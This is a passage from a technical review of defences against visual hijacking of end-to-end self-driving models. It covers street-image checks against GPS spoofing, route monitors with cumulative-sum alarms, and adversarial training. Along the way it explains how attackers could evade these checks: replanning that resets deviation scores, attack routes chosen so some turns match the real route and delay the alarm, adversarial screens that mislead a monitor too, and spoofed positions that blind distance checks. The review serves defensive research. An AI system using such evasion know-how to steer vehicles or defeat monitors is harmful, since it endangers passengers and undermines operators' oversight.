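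Visual odometry doesn't need a map or a stored set of images, which is an advantage for a drone. A car usually has wheel sensors and a map already, so it gains less. Aldeen and colleagues point out that errors in visual odometry build up over long distances, and that rain and fog make it less accurate.

### Recognising the street

A false route with matching turns still places the car on the wrong street, and streets usually look different from one another. Zeng and colleagues therefore suggested that software compare signs and landmarks with a digital map.

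*SEEK+* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares dashcam images with Google Street View pictures taken near the reported position. The software first adjusts the brightness of the dashcam images, then removes vehicles and other obstructions and fills the gaps with an estimate of the background. It also alters the Street View pictures to better match the season and lighting of the drive. Finally, a network determines whether 20 seconds of dashcam images and the corresponding Street View pictures show the same trip.

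Using a sequence of images makes a large difference, because single images are hard to match. With the best existing method, the top match for a dashcam image was the correct picture 52% of the time. It was within 10 metres of the right place 69% of the time, and within 50 metres 80% of the time. Matching is hard partly because a slow or stationary car records almost the same view several times. A dashcam's view is also narrow, and traffic often blocks it.

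Jiang and colleagues took 4,000 trips of about 40 seconds each from a public collection of driving videos. They created attacks by replacing true GPS positions with false ones. In the more difficult attack, the false positions formed a continuous track. The table shows the results when every position in the sequence was false. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming that a "positive" is a genuine trip, as Jiang and colleagues define it.

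| Conditions | Accuracy | Genuine trips rejected | False tracks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 92.0% | 4.7% | 11.3% |
| Cloudy | 89.0% | 6.9% | 15.2% |
| Rain | 80.8% | 18.4% | 20.0% |
| Dark | 82.5% | 9.4% | 25.6% |

Even the best of these rates is too high for a single result to justify an alarm. A car that checked its position every 20 seconds would wrongly reject it about eight times an hour in sunshine and 33 times an hour in rain. The figures for rain are less certain, because only 22 of the 1,000 trips set aside for testing were rainy.

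Waiting for three mismatches in a row before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms. If errors were independent, false alarms would occur about once in 160 hours of driving in sunshine and about once every three hours in rain. The check would detect about 70% of false tracks within a minute in sunshine and about half in rain. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one new building or a wet lens can affect many images in a row.

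Jiang and colleagues compared SEEK+ with DeepPOSE, an earlier detector that reconstructs a car's path from its motion sensors. DeepPOSE was right 78% to 80% of the time against continuous false tracks, in all weather and light. SEEK+ was much better in sunshine, but less than one percentage point better in rain. DeepPOSE relies on the shape of the path, so a false route with matching turns should be much harder for it to detect than for a check that recognises the street.

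Such a route may also be harder for SEEK+ than these figures suggest. The false tracks came from other trips chosen at random, and the collection includes trips in New York and San Francisco. A street in Manhattan is easier to tell from one in San Francisco than from the next street over. An attacker trying to stay hidden would prefer a nearby street of a similar kind. To measure protection against this attack, researchers would need to test false tracks on parallel streets in the same neighbourhood.

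SEEK+ was also less accurate when only some of the positions in a sequence were false. Jiang and colleagues argue that an attack this limited would probably not hijack a vehicle. But at the start of any attack, most of the positions from the last 20 seconds are still true, so a car would have to travel some distance under attack before the check became reliable.

### Changed scenes and missing signs

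Street View pictures may be several years old, so a new shopfront or building site can make a genuine position look false. The steps SEEK+ uses to reduce such differences are important, because without them the network comparing image sequences was right 71% of the time in sunshine and 60% in the dark. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Adjusting the brightness helped most at night, while removing vehicles from the images was the most useful single step in sunshine.

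Pictures that face the wrong way also cause false alarms. Jiang and colleagues replaced some Street View images with others taken at the same spots but facing random directions. With a tenth of the images replaced, between 2% and 4% of genuine trips failed to match, depending on the city and the light. With half replaced, 18% failed in New York in sunshine and 26% in San Francisco in the dark. The replacements didn't make attacks harder to detect.

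A robotaxi company could avoid some of these problems by using its own pictures. Its cars often drive the same streets, with identical cameras at the same height, and could record each street by day and by night. This would probably reduce false alarms, although nobody has measured by how much. The company would have to protect the pictures as carefully as its maps.

Street names and shop signs are more specific evidence of location than a street's general appearance. *Defending Against GPS Spoofing by Analyzing Visual Cues*, a Virginia Tech thesis, describes a detector that uses only the text visible in street scenes. In simulated attacks on routes in two cities, it was more than 98% accurate when over half the positions on a route were false. The detector used panoramic images, which show signs on every side. A forward-facing camera would capture fewer signs, and many residential streets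 and long stretches of motorway have almost no text.

An attacker could also try to deceive the street check. Zeng and colleagues think it very unlikely that anyone could alter all the signs and landmarks along a route, but they warn that small changes to an image can fool a network. SEEK+ has a step that removes vehicles, which might provide some protection against a screen on the car ahead because it would erase the screen along with the car. The attacker's picture would then be left out of the comparison, but the driving agent would still receive it.

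## Detecting a wrong route over time

A car's position estimate can be accurate to a few centimetres while the car is on the wrong road. To notice this, software has to compare the car's path with the route the passenger asked for and keep a record over the whole trip, because a single missed turn may be an ordinary mistake. Sun and colleagues suggested looking for such anomalies in the first version of their JackZebra paper, but they didn't build a detector.

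### Why safety alarms miss a wrong turn

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes goals that a self-driving car must meet at every moment, such as avoiding collisions, from goals it meets once, such as arriving. Alarms used during driving mostly cover collisions and similar dangers. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), for example, one monitor checks that the car is working correctly and safely, and another looks for unfamiliar scenes. A smooth wrong turn into an ordinary street on a green light would probably set off neither. Checks on results seem uncommon in general. In the survey *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 16% of the 34 people who answered a question about monitoring said they check that commanded actions have the intended effect.

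In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a car in a simple driving simulator checkpoints to pass, areas to avoid and a limited budget for the trip. They injected faulty high-level commands that made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or fall too far behind. In 108 runs each, three monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults. A monitor that checked the current state of the trip detected 41%, but the car completed only 44% of its trips, no more than without a monitor, often because the alarm came too late. Predicting several steps ahead raised detection to 59% and completed trips to 73%.

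This monitor checks each command before the car carries it out. That wouldn't help against JackZebra, where the command is correct but the driving agent doesn't follow it. The monitor would approve "turn left", and the car would then go straight on. A defence against visual hijacking has to check the path the agent plans or the turn the car makes.

How smoothly a car drives is no better as a warning sign, because the cars attacked in JackZebra drove at least as smoothly as cars instructed to take the same route. Rough driving at a junction may even be evidence against an attack, since leaving the road was the most common natural failure in the tests by Gao and colleagues.

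An alarm for unfamiliar images might react to the attacker's screen. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested one such alarm, SelfOracle, in *Drive the Thoughts*. It flags camera images that a network trained on ordinary driving reproduces poorly. The better of two versions flagged 3 of 9 dangerous plans and 16 of 91 safe ones. None of these scenes contained an attack, so the result is little evidence of how SelfOracle would respond to a screen. The false alarms are still discouraging, because city streets already have many odd-looking advertisements that could trigger more of them.

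### Building a route monitor

Suppose a robotaxi in a city of 100-metre blocks must drive north for 300 metres, turn left, and drive west for 400 metres to the station. Before it leaves, the operator signs a list of the route's road segments and the manoeuvre at each junction: straight, straight, left, straight, straight, straight. The route monitor keeps its own copy, which neither the route planner nor the driving agent can overwrite.

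During the trip, the monitor has to track how far the car has got along its list of waypoints. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026), which concerns robots that follow directions given in words, labels test runs by always setting the target to the closest waypoint ahead and never moving it back. If the robot gets further from its target for several steps in a row, the run counts as off course from the first of those steps. Never moving the target back would also help a car whose route crosses the same junction twice, because the software could otherwise confuse the two visits.

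At each junction, the monitor compares the car's change of heading with the exits on the map. If the gyroscope records 88 degrees to the left and the map has exits to the left, straight ahead and to the right, the car has turned left. If two exits are almost parallel, the monitor should record "uncertain" and wait. The comparison doesn't need the camera, so a false picture can't affect it directly.

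The monitor also measures the car's distance from the authorised route $R_0$:

$$d_t = \min_{q \in R_0}\lVert x_t - q\rVert,$$

where $x_t$ is the car's position and $q$ is any point on the route. With ordinary GNSS, 30 metres might be a reasonable limit. A car that goes straight on at a right-angled crossing exceeds it after another 30 metres, but at a fork of 10 degrees this takes about 170 metres. The distance check is slower than the turn check at most crossings, but it also catches a car that leaves the route between junctions, for example by driving into a yard.

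Both checks work only after the car has moved. An end-to-end model plans a path before the car moves, so a monitor might be able to warn earlier by comparing the end of that path with the authorised road. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) uses a similar test to score whether a model follows turn commands, requiring the car to finish within 15 metres of the end of the reference route.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest there may be little to detect before the junction. They started the same model on the same turn from slightly different positions, headings and speeds. Ten metres before the junction, four starts in five were heading within 2 degrees of the starts that made the turn, and two in five of these went on to fail. The paths separated inside the junction. Five metres past the entry, the failing car was further off the human driver's heading in 82% of the pairs they compared. These were natural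 errors, and an attack might look different, but a monitor will probably not detect a wrong turn until the car is making it.

*Comfortably Stuck* describes another signal that takes almost no computing. The standard controller in Bench2Drive calculates one steering angle toward a point on the model's planned path and another toward the route's next target point, and it can replace the model's steering with the second angle. A monitor could record the gap between the two angles without changing the steering. The gap would also widen when the car went around a parked lorry, so the monitor should react only if the gap lasted.

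### How replanning can hide a hijack

At the third junction on the way to the station, an attacker makes the car go straight on instead of left. An ordinary planner responds as a satellite navigation system would, by working out a new route from the car's current position, with a left turn at the next junction. The attacker makes the car go straight on there too, and the planner produces another route.

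Each new route starts at the car's current position, so the car's distance from its current route resets to zero. If the monitor also resets its count of missed turns, the count never exceeds one. After five missed turns, the car is 500 metres from the authorised route, but the log shows six valid routes and the car is exactly on the latest one.

To prevent this, the monitor has to keep the original route and carry its score over from one plan to the next. It still needs the fresh route, because the original list no longer shows what the car should do at the next junction. *SafeDriveVLA* avoids this problem by counting every later turn as failed once the model has missed one. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a monitor that did the same would soon raise an alarm after any single mistake. A fairer rule is to count another mismatch only if the car fails to follow the way back.

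The extra distance caused by the detours gives a further check that replanning can't reset:

$$E_t = D_t + L(x_t) - L_0.$$

Here $D_t$ is the distance driven so far, $L(x_t)$ is the shortest remaining distance to the destination, and $L_0$ is the length of the original route. In the example, every block beyond the missed turn adds 100 metres of driving out and 100 metres of driving back, so five blocks add a kilometre to a 700-metre trip. *How to Eliminate Detour Behaviors in E-hailing?* (2019) covers a related problem, human ride-hailing drivers who take needless detours.

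Extra distance is a poor early warning in a street grid. If the station were five blocks further north as well as four blocks west, the car could go straight on five times without lengthening its trip. An attacker could therefore lead it part of the way toward another destination, and only the turn check would detect this.

### How many missed turns should raise an alarm?

One way to decide is a cumulative-sum test, which gives each junction a score according to how much more likely the result is under attack than in normal driving. Suppose a mismatch has a probability of 0.02 in normal driving and 0.9 under attack. These figures are assumptions for the sake of the example. The scores are then

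$$\ell_{\text{mismatch}} = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.02} = \ln 45 \approx 3.8, \qquad \ell_{\text{match}} = \ln\frac{0.1}{0.98} \approx -2.3.$$

The monitor adds up the scores but never lets the total fall below zero:

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + \ell_k).$$

With an alarm threshold of 6.9, one missed turn brings the total to 3.8, and a second in a row brings it to 7.6, which sets off the alarm. If the car instead handles the next two junctions correctly, the total returns to zero. The total cannot go below zero, because a long stretch of correct driving would then let an attacker cause more missed turns before the alarm went off.

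The threshold is the natural logarithm of 1,000, which guarantees an average of at least 1,000 junctions between false alarms if the assumed probabilities are right and mistakes are independent. The actual average in this example is about 2,550, because a false alarm almost always takes two mistakes in a row. A car that passes 20 junctions on a typical trip would average one false alarm in about 130 trips.

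An alarm that requires two missed turns comes too late to stop a short hijack. If the attacker needs only one wrong turn, the score peaks at 3.8 and the alarm never sounds. Of the 34 successful JackZebra hijacks against each driving agent, 24 involved only one or two junctions, so at best the alarm would have sounded at the last junction before the attacker's destination. Lowering the threshold to just under 3.8 would catch a single wrong turn, but would also cause a false alarm on about one ordinary trip in three.

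The alarm can sound sooner if the car misses fewer turns in normal driving. The table shows the scores recalculated for different normal miss rates, with the threshold and the 0.9 probability of a missed turn under attack unchanged.

| Chance of a mismatch in normal driving | Mismatches in a row before an alarm | Average junctions between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 | 2,000 |
| 2% | 2 | 2,550 |
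| 20% | 5 | about 2,700 |

A single wrong turn would be enough evidence of manipulation only if the car, without interference, made such a mistake at fewer than about one in 1,100 junctions.

Current end-to-end models vary widely in how often they miss turns. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the WA-JEPA model missed 42% of the turns on one simulator, while the garage model missed none on two of the three simulators, although it failed many turns in other ways. The researchers' own retrained model missed between 0% and 2%. These figures cover only junctions where the route required a turn, so the rate over all junctions on a trip would probably be lower. A monitor's designer would have to measure that rate for the particular car.

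The test software can distort that measurement. If Bench2Drive's controller steers toward the route whenever the model doesn't, the model will seem to miss fewer turns than it does. *Comfortably Stuck* reports that a program that had no sensor input and drove toward the target points at a constant speed scored almost as well on ten routes as two widely cited driving models.

Mistakes also tend to cluster, since heavy rain or a map error can affect several junctions in a row. If one mistake raised the chance of another at the next junction from 2% to 30%, false alarms would come about every 170 junctions instead of every 2,550.

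The assumed 0.9 also favors the defender. It fits Sun and colleagues' experiment, in which the attacker's route differed from the victim's at every junction, but on a longer trip the two routes would often match. An attacker who knew about the test could deliberately choose a route with such matches. If every second junction matched, the total would run 3.8, 1.5, 5.3, 3.0, 6.86, 4.6 and 8.4, and the alarm would sound only at the fourth wrong turn. The attacker would still have to find a route with that many matches, which the street layout may not allow.

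### Closures, detours and passengers who change their minds

The monitor needs a way to accept new routes, or roadworks would set off false alarms. Suppose a closed street forces the car to make three turns that are not on its list. If the operator signs the whole detour before the car reaches it, the monitor replaces that part of the list and the score stays at zero. Without that approval, the alarm would sound at the second turn.

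The reason for a route change needs as much protection as the route. For example, a passenger could confirm a new destination through the booking app. "The planner found a better route" should not count as a reason, because the planner would report the same thing after every wrong turn in a hijack. The car may still follow the planner's suggestion, but the monitor does not reset its score.

Some legitimate route changes have no signature. For example, a police officer may wave the car past its turn, and the car has to obey. The two-mismatch rule raises no alarm in this case as long as the car then follows the route back. Cases like this are a good reason not to react strongly to a single missed turn.

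Timing can also make a correct manoeuvre look like a mistake. *PlanContext* (2026) tests how driving models respond when the navigation command changes. In some cases the car can take the new turn at once, in others the turn is still too far ahead, and in others the road has no such turn. The most awkward change comes after the car has committed to a turn, for example when "left" becomes "straight" halfway through a left turn. The monitor should therefore record when each command arrives and check the manoeuvre against the command in force when the car committed to it.

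Ending the trip is another way to evade monitoring. *Safe2Hail* (2026), a proposal for ride-hailing in East Africa, points out that passengers lose trip sharing, GPS monitoring and emergency alerts once a trip is cancelled or ends early. It recommends continuing to track the trip for a while afterwards. A robotaxi operator could go further, treating a cancellation like any other change of route and monitoring the trip until the passenger gets out at an approved place.

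Tsai and Hariri found that on trips without faults, their monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. The shares of completed trips suggest that they ran only six trips for each setting, so the differences between settings mean little. Even a 1% rate would cause many unnecessary interventions in a car that makes such decisions all day.

### What taxi and bus data show

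Researchers who look for suspicious taxi trips usually have no authorised route to compare them with, so their software learns from past trips which roads drivers normally take and flags unusual choices.

Mbuya, Pfoser and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Graph Enhanced Trajectory Anomaly Detection*, trained a network to predict the next road segment of a trip. Its score is

$$A = \sum_i c_i \ell_i,$$

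where $\ell_i$ is large if the network gave the chosen segment a low probability, and $c_i$ is large if the network was confident. A driver who takes one of three equally popular roads adds little to the score. One who turns off where nearly everybody goes straight adds a lot. The sum resembles the cumulative-sum test, but with probabilities from past traffic in place of the passenger's route.

No public collection of trips has labelled anomalies, so the researchers made their own. They took records of taxi trips in Porto, removed part of the route and had software find a way round. One trip in 20 contained such a detour. The detector's F1 score was 0.70 for short detours and 0.76 for detours of any length. If an F1 of 0.70 came from equal rates of both kinds of error, the detector would miss three detours in ten, and three in ten of its alarms would be false. Real hijacks are much rarer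 than one trip in 20, so in practice false alarms would far outnumber true ones. The detours also led back to the original route, so every trip still ended at the right destination.

Route switching is closer to a hijack. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *CroTad*, joined the beginning of one trip to the end of another with a different destination. Each part follows a normal route, and only the combination is wrong. *Intention-aware Hierarchical Diffusion Model for Long-term Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (2025) also creates its switching anomalies by joining two half-trips.

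Xue and colleagues' detector, CroTad, evaluates short stretches of a trip in relation to the trip's starting point and destination. The table shows F1 scores for detecting the switched stretches.

| Detector | Brisbane buses | Porto taxis |
|---|---|---|
| VSAE | 0.001 | 0.51 |
| GM-VSAE | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| CroTad | 0.92 | 0.95 |

VSAE and GM-VSAE are older methods that learn to reproduce normal trips and flag any trip they reproduce badly. Both did well on random trips but very poorly on the bus data, which shows that a detector can be good at finding strange trips and still miss a normal-looking trip to the wrong place.

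CroTad's false-alarm rate is harder to judge. On the bus data, 12% of the stretches it flagged were normal. If half of all stretches were anomalous, as the method of joining trips suggests, CroTad flagged about one in seven normal stretches.

These detectors also work over much longer distances than those in the JackZebra experiments. CroTad divides the city into hexagons, roughly 130 metres across for the taxis and 350 metres for the buses, and examines five or ten of them at a time. JackZebra's victims followed the attacker's route for an average of 65 to 174 metres, depending on the number of junctions, so a whole hijack could fit inside one or two hexagons. The Porto taxis reported their positions every 15 seconds, and a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time. Computation is fast enough, since *Online Anomalous Subtrajectory Detection on Road Networks with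 Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports processing each new position in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

A robotaxi has more frequent position readings and a stored route, so a learned detector would add little inside the car. It might be useful at an operations centre as a second check on a newly approved route, for example if someone used a stolen account to send the car to an unusual place.

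### Comparing the driving with an instruction

Yu and colleagues built a monitor for Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes a sentence about its next manoeuvre and plans a path for the following 6.4 seconds. The monitor uses a language model to check whether the path matches the sentence. Giving the language model the path's position relative to the lanes on a map helped a lot, because a path that follows a bend can otherwise look like a lane change. The best version found 21 of 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 4 of 74 matching pairs.

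That false alarm rate is about 5% per plan. Alpamayo produces ten plans a second, so checking every plan would give a false alarm about every two seconds if the errors were independent. In practice the errors would often cluster because consecutive plans are similar, but a car would still need to combine many results before reacting.

A more serious problem for route integrity is that the same model produces both the sentence and the path. If a false picture led the model to go straight on, it might write "continue straight" and plan a straight path, and the two would agree. The sentences were also unreliable about routes, as human reviewers accepted only 11 of the 25 that gave the route as a reason. Replacing the sentence with the turn on the authorised list would avoid both problems, and the comparison with map lanes could stay much the same.

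*AVERT-VLN* (2026), which studies robots that navigate by written directions, does use an outside instruction. A separate monitoring network receives the directions, the current image and up to eight earlier ones, and outputs PASS or LOST. The researchers trained it on 40,000 normal runs and then on runs that included deviations. In a car, the attacker's screen would also appear in the monitor's images. A picture designed for the driving agent might not mislead a different network, but an attacker who knew about the monitor could try to design one that misled both.

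False satellite positions could defeat a route monitor more completely, because the distance $d_t$ stays near zero if the spoofed track follows the authorised route. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies radio networks, notes that earlier safety guarantees for monitors assume random errors or none, and its authors know of no work on this type of monitor that considers an attacker corrupting the inputs. The risk of spoofing is another reason to measure turns with the gyroscope and wheel sensors and use GNSS only as a further check.

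Nobody appears to have tested a route monitor against a visual hijack. The revised version of Sun and colleagues' paper tests only one defence, the image filter. A first experiment wouldn't be difficult, because their software is public and each simulated run has a known authorised route. Researchers could add a monitor, repeat the 39 hijacks, and record how far each car had gone when the alarm sounded. They would also need to run many ordinary trips with closures and detours to count false alarms. The tests should also include longer hijacks in which some of the attacker's turns match the passenger's route.

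## Training the driving model to resist a steady push

A driving model that resisted the attacker's picture would avoid the wrong turn, which a route monitor reports only once the car is making it. In the first version of their JackZebra paper, Sun and colleagues suggested training models to resist persistent bias from outside as well as momentary errors. They gave no formula and didn't train a model this way, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on other attacks.

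### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Many end-to-end models learn by imitation. The training software gives the network a recorded camera image, compares its plan with what an expert driver did next, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Suppose that over four decisions, one network alternates between turning the car 1 degree too far right and 1 degree too far left, while another turns it 1 degree too far right every time. Both have a mean squared error of 1, so training penalizes them equally. But the first car ends up pointing the right way, while the second is 4 degrees off. A rotation of that size spoiled some turns in Gao and colleagues' tests.

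Recorded data also don't show how the network's errors build up, because each new image shows the road from where the expert drove, rather than from where the network's last error would have put the car.

On the road, an agent can see that it is pointing the wrong way and correct part of the error. Suppose an outside push adds $b$ degrees at each decision, and the agent removes a fraction $k$ of the heading error $h$ it already has. Then

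$$h_{t+1} = (1-k)\,h_t + b,$$

and the error settles at $b/k$. With a push of 1 degree and a correction of one fifth, the car stays 5 degrees off for as long as the push lasts. A push of the same size that alternated between left and right would never turn it more than 1 degree off. This simple model ignores the car's sideways position, but it shows that a defender can either weaken the push or strengthen the correction.

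One way to express Sun and colleagues' proposal is to add a penalty on the average error over a window of $w$ decisions. This is an illustration and not their formula:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n-w+1}\sum_{t=w}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t} e_i\right)^2.$$

Here $e_t$ is the error at decision $t$, measured against correct driving on the authorised route, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new penalty. With a window of four and $\lambda = 3$, the alternating errors still give a loss of 1, but the steady errors give a loss of 4.

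Averaging errors over a longer window makes weaker pushes easier to detect. Suppose a network makes random errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and a picture shifts each decision 0.3 degrees to the right. The expected squared error of a single decision rises from 1 to 1.09, which is easy to overlook. Over a window of 20 decisions, the expected square of the average error rises from 0.05 to 0.14, nearly three times as much. Without correction, the same push would turn the car 6 degrees over those 20 decisions.

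However, a window mustn't extend across a junction. Ten errors to the right before the junction and ten to the left after it average to zero, even though the car may have taken the wrong road in between.

JackZebra's pictures also push the car sometimes one way and sometimes the other, because the attacker corrects its course in both directions. But the difference between the car's path and its authorised route persists. If the route turns left and the car goes straight on, every decision through the junction is wrong in the same direction. The training software therefore has to know the correct turn, as it would if it used the alternative commands from Wu, Steiner and colleagues' work on navigation.

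Adding the penalty to ordinary training would remove only the network's own steady errors. The network can learn to resist an outside push only if its training includes one.

### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training supplies that push. For each training image, an opponent searches for the change that causes the largest error, and the software then adjusts the network to reduce the error on the changed image. In symbols, the network's parameters $\theta$ solve

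$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right],$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct plan, $f_\theta$ the network, and $\delta$ the opponent's change. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the opponent may make, for example small changes to every pixel or any change within a rectangle. Since the network trains only against changes in $\Delta$, it may not resist anything else.

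*Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tests a driving agent in the CARLA simulator. The agent uses one network to detect lanes and another to choose the steering angle. Image changes designed to mislead the steering network quickly made the car fail, but random noise of the same size had a negligible effect. An agent can therefore pass a test with noisy images and still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack. Adversarial training of the steering network made the agent safer in closed-loop driving, where each decision affects the next camera image. The attacker in these tests knew the network's parameters and altered the image inside the software.

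An end-to-end driving model usually has several modules, such as object detection, prediction and planning. According to *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024), these modules have different objectives, so reducing each one's error separately may not make the whole model more robust. The paper recommends giving priority to the modules that most affect the final plan. To protect the route, training should include errors in the choice of road, because a network could detect every car and lane correctly and still plan the wrong turn.

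Even successful training may leave some of the push. If it cut the push from 1 degree per decision to a quarter of a degree, a car that made no corrections would still drift 4 degrees off, but in 16 decisions rather than four. JackZebra also doesn't need every picture to work. When the attacker changed the picture, SimLingo's steering moved in the intended direction 73.3% of the time and TCP's 78.8%, yet most of the hijacks succeeded. If training made single pictures only somewhat less reliable, the attacker's feedback loop could still steer the car off its route.

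### Pushes linked across time

Most adversarial training for agents that act repeatedly lets the opponent choose each push independently. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, compare this to a wind that blows hard to the southeast at one moment and to the northwest at the next. They add a limit on how quickly the push can change:

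$$\lVert\delta_t\rVert \le \epsilon, \qquad \lVert\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\rVert \le \bar\epsilon.$$

If the largest push is 1 and the largest change per step is 0.2, the opponent needs ten steps to go from a full push right to a full push left. The limit on change, $\bar\epsilon$, has no effect if it is at least twice the limit on the push, $\epsilon$.

Training against a time-linked opponent makes the most damaging linked sequences easier to find, because that opponent has fewer options than an independent one. An agent that resisted every independent sequence would resist the linked ones too, but training finds only some of the possible attacks. Liang and colleagues also argue that preparing for unrealistic sequences can make an agent too cautious.

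The method, GRAD, treats training as a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It keeps collections of agents and opponents. In each round, it trains a new agent against a mixture of the existing opponents, then a new opponent against a mixture of the agents, and recalculates both mixtures. Training continues until neither side can gain much by changing. Using mixtures prevents the agent from specialising in the latest opponent and forgetting how to handle earlier ones.

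Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on five simulated bodies, ranging from a single leg to a humanoid, that had to walk, run or hop. For each finished agent, they trained a new opponent to find its weaknesses. When time-linked changes affected what the agents sensed, GRAD scored 45% higher on average than the best alternative. The alternatives included an established method retrained with time-linked attacks, so GRAD's advantage didn't come only from training against such attacks.

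On the humanoid, they also tested attacks that altered the agent's actions. GRAD scored 17% higher than the alternatives against independent attacks and 40% higher against linked ones. A humanoid trained with WocaR, an earlier robust method, kept its balance reasonably well under independent attacks but tended to fall to one side under linked ones. Without an attacker, GRAD scored about as well as the other methods, so its robustness did little harm to normal movement. Its main drawback was the computation required, because the game can take several rounds to settle.

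This is the closest experiment to Sun and colleagues' proposal, but it differs from a route hijack in important ways. The agents received measurements of their own bodies instead of camera images, and Liang and colleagues leave image-based agents for future work. A push that changes slowly can also swing from side to side, so limiting how quickly it changes doesn't by itself create a persistent bias.

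The opponent's goal also differed from a hijacker's. It was trained to lower the agent's reward, whereas a hijacker doesn't need the vehicle to drive badly. If the reward covers only progress, comfort and collisions, a perfect hijack doesn't lower it, so training gives the opponent no incentive to learn one. This kind of training can address route integrity only if the reward includes a term for following the correct sequence of turns.

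### Adversarial training of driving agents

Several groups have applied adversarial training to driving, mostly to prevent crashes. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), an agent called CARRL learned to drive while an opponent disturbed it. Without disturbance, both CARRL and an ordinary agent succeeded in every test. Under the strongest disturbance, CARRL succeeded 61.33% of the time, compared with 38.67% for the best alternative. It drove more cautiously than the ordinary agent, which the paper describes as a reasonable trade for safety. The method concentrates on occasional critical moments, whereas a hijacker can push gently for most of a journey.

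Other work trains agents against dangerous traffic instead of false images. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) generates hostile situations that the agent can still solve, and selects them to suit what it is ready to learn. Compared with an earlier form of adversarial training, this method reduced the crash rate by 26% and needed 59% as many training steps to reach the same performance. The approach could also apply to route hijacking, since a network can't learn much from an image that hides the entire junction.

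*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares agents trained adversarially with the same earlier method, CAT, and with a new method, SAGE, on replays of normal traffic. The SAGE agent completed 77% of its routes on average, and the CAT agent completed 67%. The SAGE agent also drove faster, with a similar collision rate. How much adversarial training worsens normal driving therefore depends partly on which attacks the agent trains against.

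That drawback was clearer in experiments by Wu, Zhou and colleagues, reported in *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*. They retrained an end-to-end driving agent while attacking its steering commands after it had chosen them. The agent then coped better with interference but drove worse without it. Changing the mix of attacked and normal drives helped only partly.

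They also tried a progressive neural network, which keeps the original network unchanged and adds a second one to handle attacks. This preserved normal driving and worked better under attack than retraining a single network. But it required prior knowledge of the attacker's strategy, so the second network might not help against a new kind of attack.

### Modular and end-to-end agents under steering interference

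Wu, Zhou and colleagues also compared their end-to-end agent with CARLA's built-in autopilot, a modular agent that plans a path from the map and follows it with feedback controllers. Both had to overtake six slower cars on a simulated motorway while an attacker tried to cause a side collision by interfering with the steering. The researchers ran ten tests at each of 13 attack strengths.

Collisions became the usual result at an average interference of about 0.6 for the modular agent and 0.5 for the end-to-end agent, on a scale where 1 is the steering system's own limit. Successful attacks took an average of 1.14 seconds against the modular agent and 0.87 seconds against the end-to-end agent. The modular agent also stayed closer to its planned path under mild interference. Its controller continually measured the distance from that path and steered back, which corresponds to a large $k$ in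 the simple model above. The end-to-end agent had learned to balance path following against speed and other goals.

A later study, *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025), complicates the comparison. The modular agent handled weak interference well but was highly vulnerable to strong interference. The end-to-end agent followed its path less precisely but coped better with strong interference. Another agent, whose network receives measurements such as the deviation from the path instead of images, was stable under weak interference but deteriorated sharply beyond a certain strength.

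All three agents smooth their steering, which helps much less against a steady push than against a changing one. Each command is 90% the previous command and 10% the new adjustment, so an attacker can change it only a little at a time. If the interference switches direction at every step, smoothing reduces its effect to about 5% of its full size. If it always pushes the same way and the agent doesn't correct for it, 65% of the push reaches the steering after ten steps, or one second, and eventually all of it does.

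To combine the strengths of both designs, Wu, Lou and colleagues added a learned correction to the modular agent's controller. A detector predicts how the car should move and switches the correction on only when the actual movement is abnormal, which should limit side effects in normal driving. The system reduced deviation from the planned path by up to 78% under attack.

This wouldn't stop a visual hijack of an end-to-end model, because the false picture changes the planned path. The controller then follows the wrong path accurately, and the detector finds nothing abnormal because the car is moving as commanded. Steering feedback protects the route only if the planned path comes from the authorised route.

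Some agents do have such a link. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Fung and colleagues (2025) placed printed patterns in CARLA to try to steer cars into the opposite lane on a straight road or make them miss a bend. The patterns misled the networks in two agents, TCP and NEAT, but the cars kept to their lanes. Like Bench2Drive's controller, both agents have a rule that steers toward the next target point when the planned path points too far away from it. The rule kept the car in its lane even when the researchers replaced the network's output with a constant left turn.

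With the rule switched off, TCP left its lane. NEAT still followed the bend, probably because of its controller. Wong and colleagues calculated that the rule alone made steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. But they tested driving at only two locations, and the patterns could still stop every agent they tried.

These results are hard to reconcile with JackZebra's success against TCP. Wong and colleagues' patterns stayed in one place, while JackZebra's picture travels with the victim and changes in response to its steering. The two teams also used different releases of CARLA, and it isn't clear whether the same rule was active in both. Repeating the hijacks with the rule on and off would show how much protection it gives. Even if the rule worked, it would protect only against false pictures, because a spoofed position would make it steer toward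 the wrong place.

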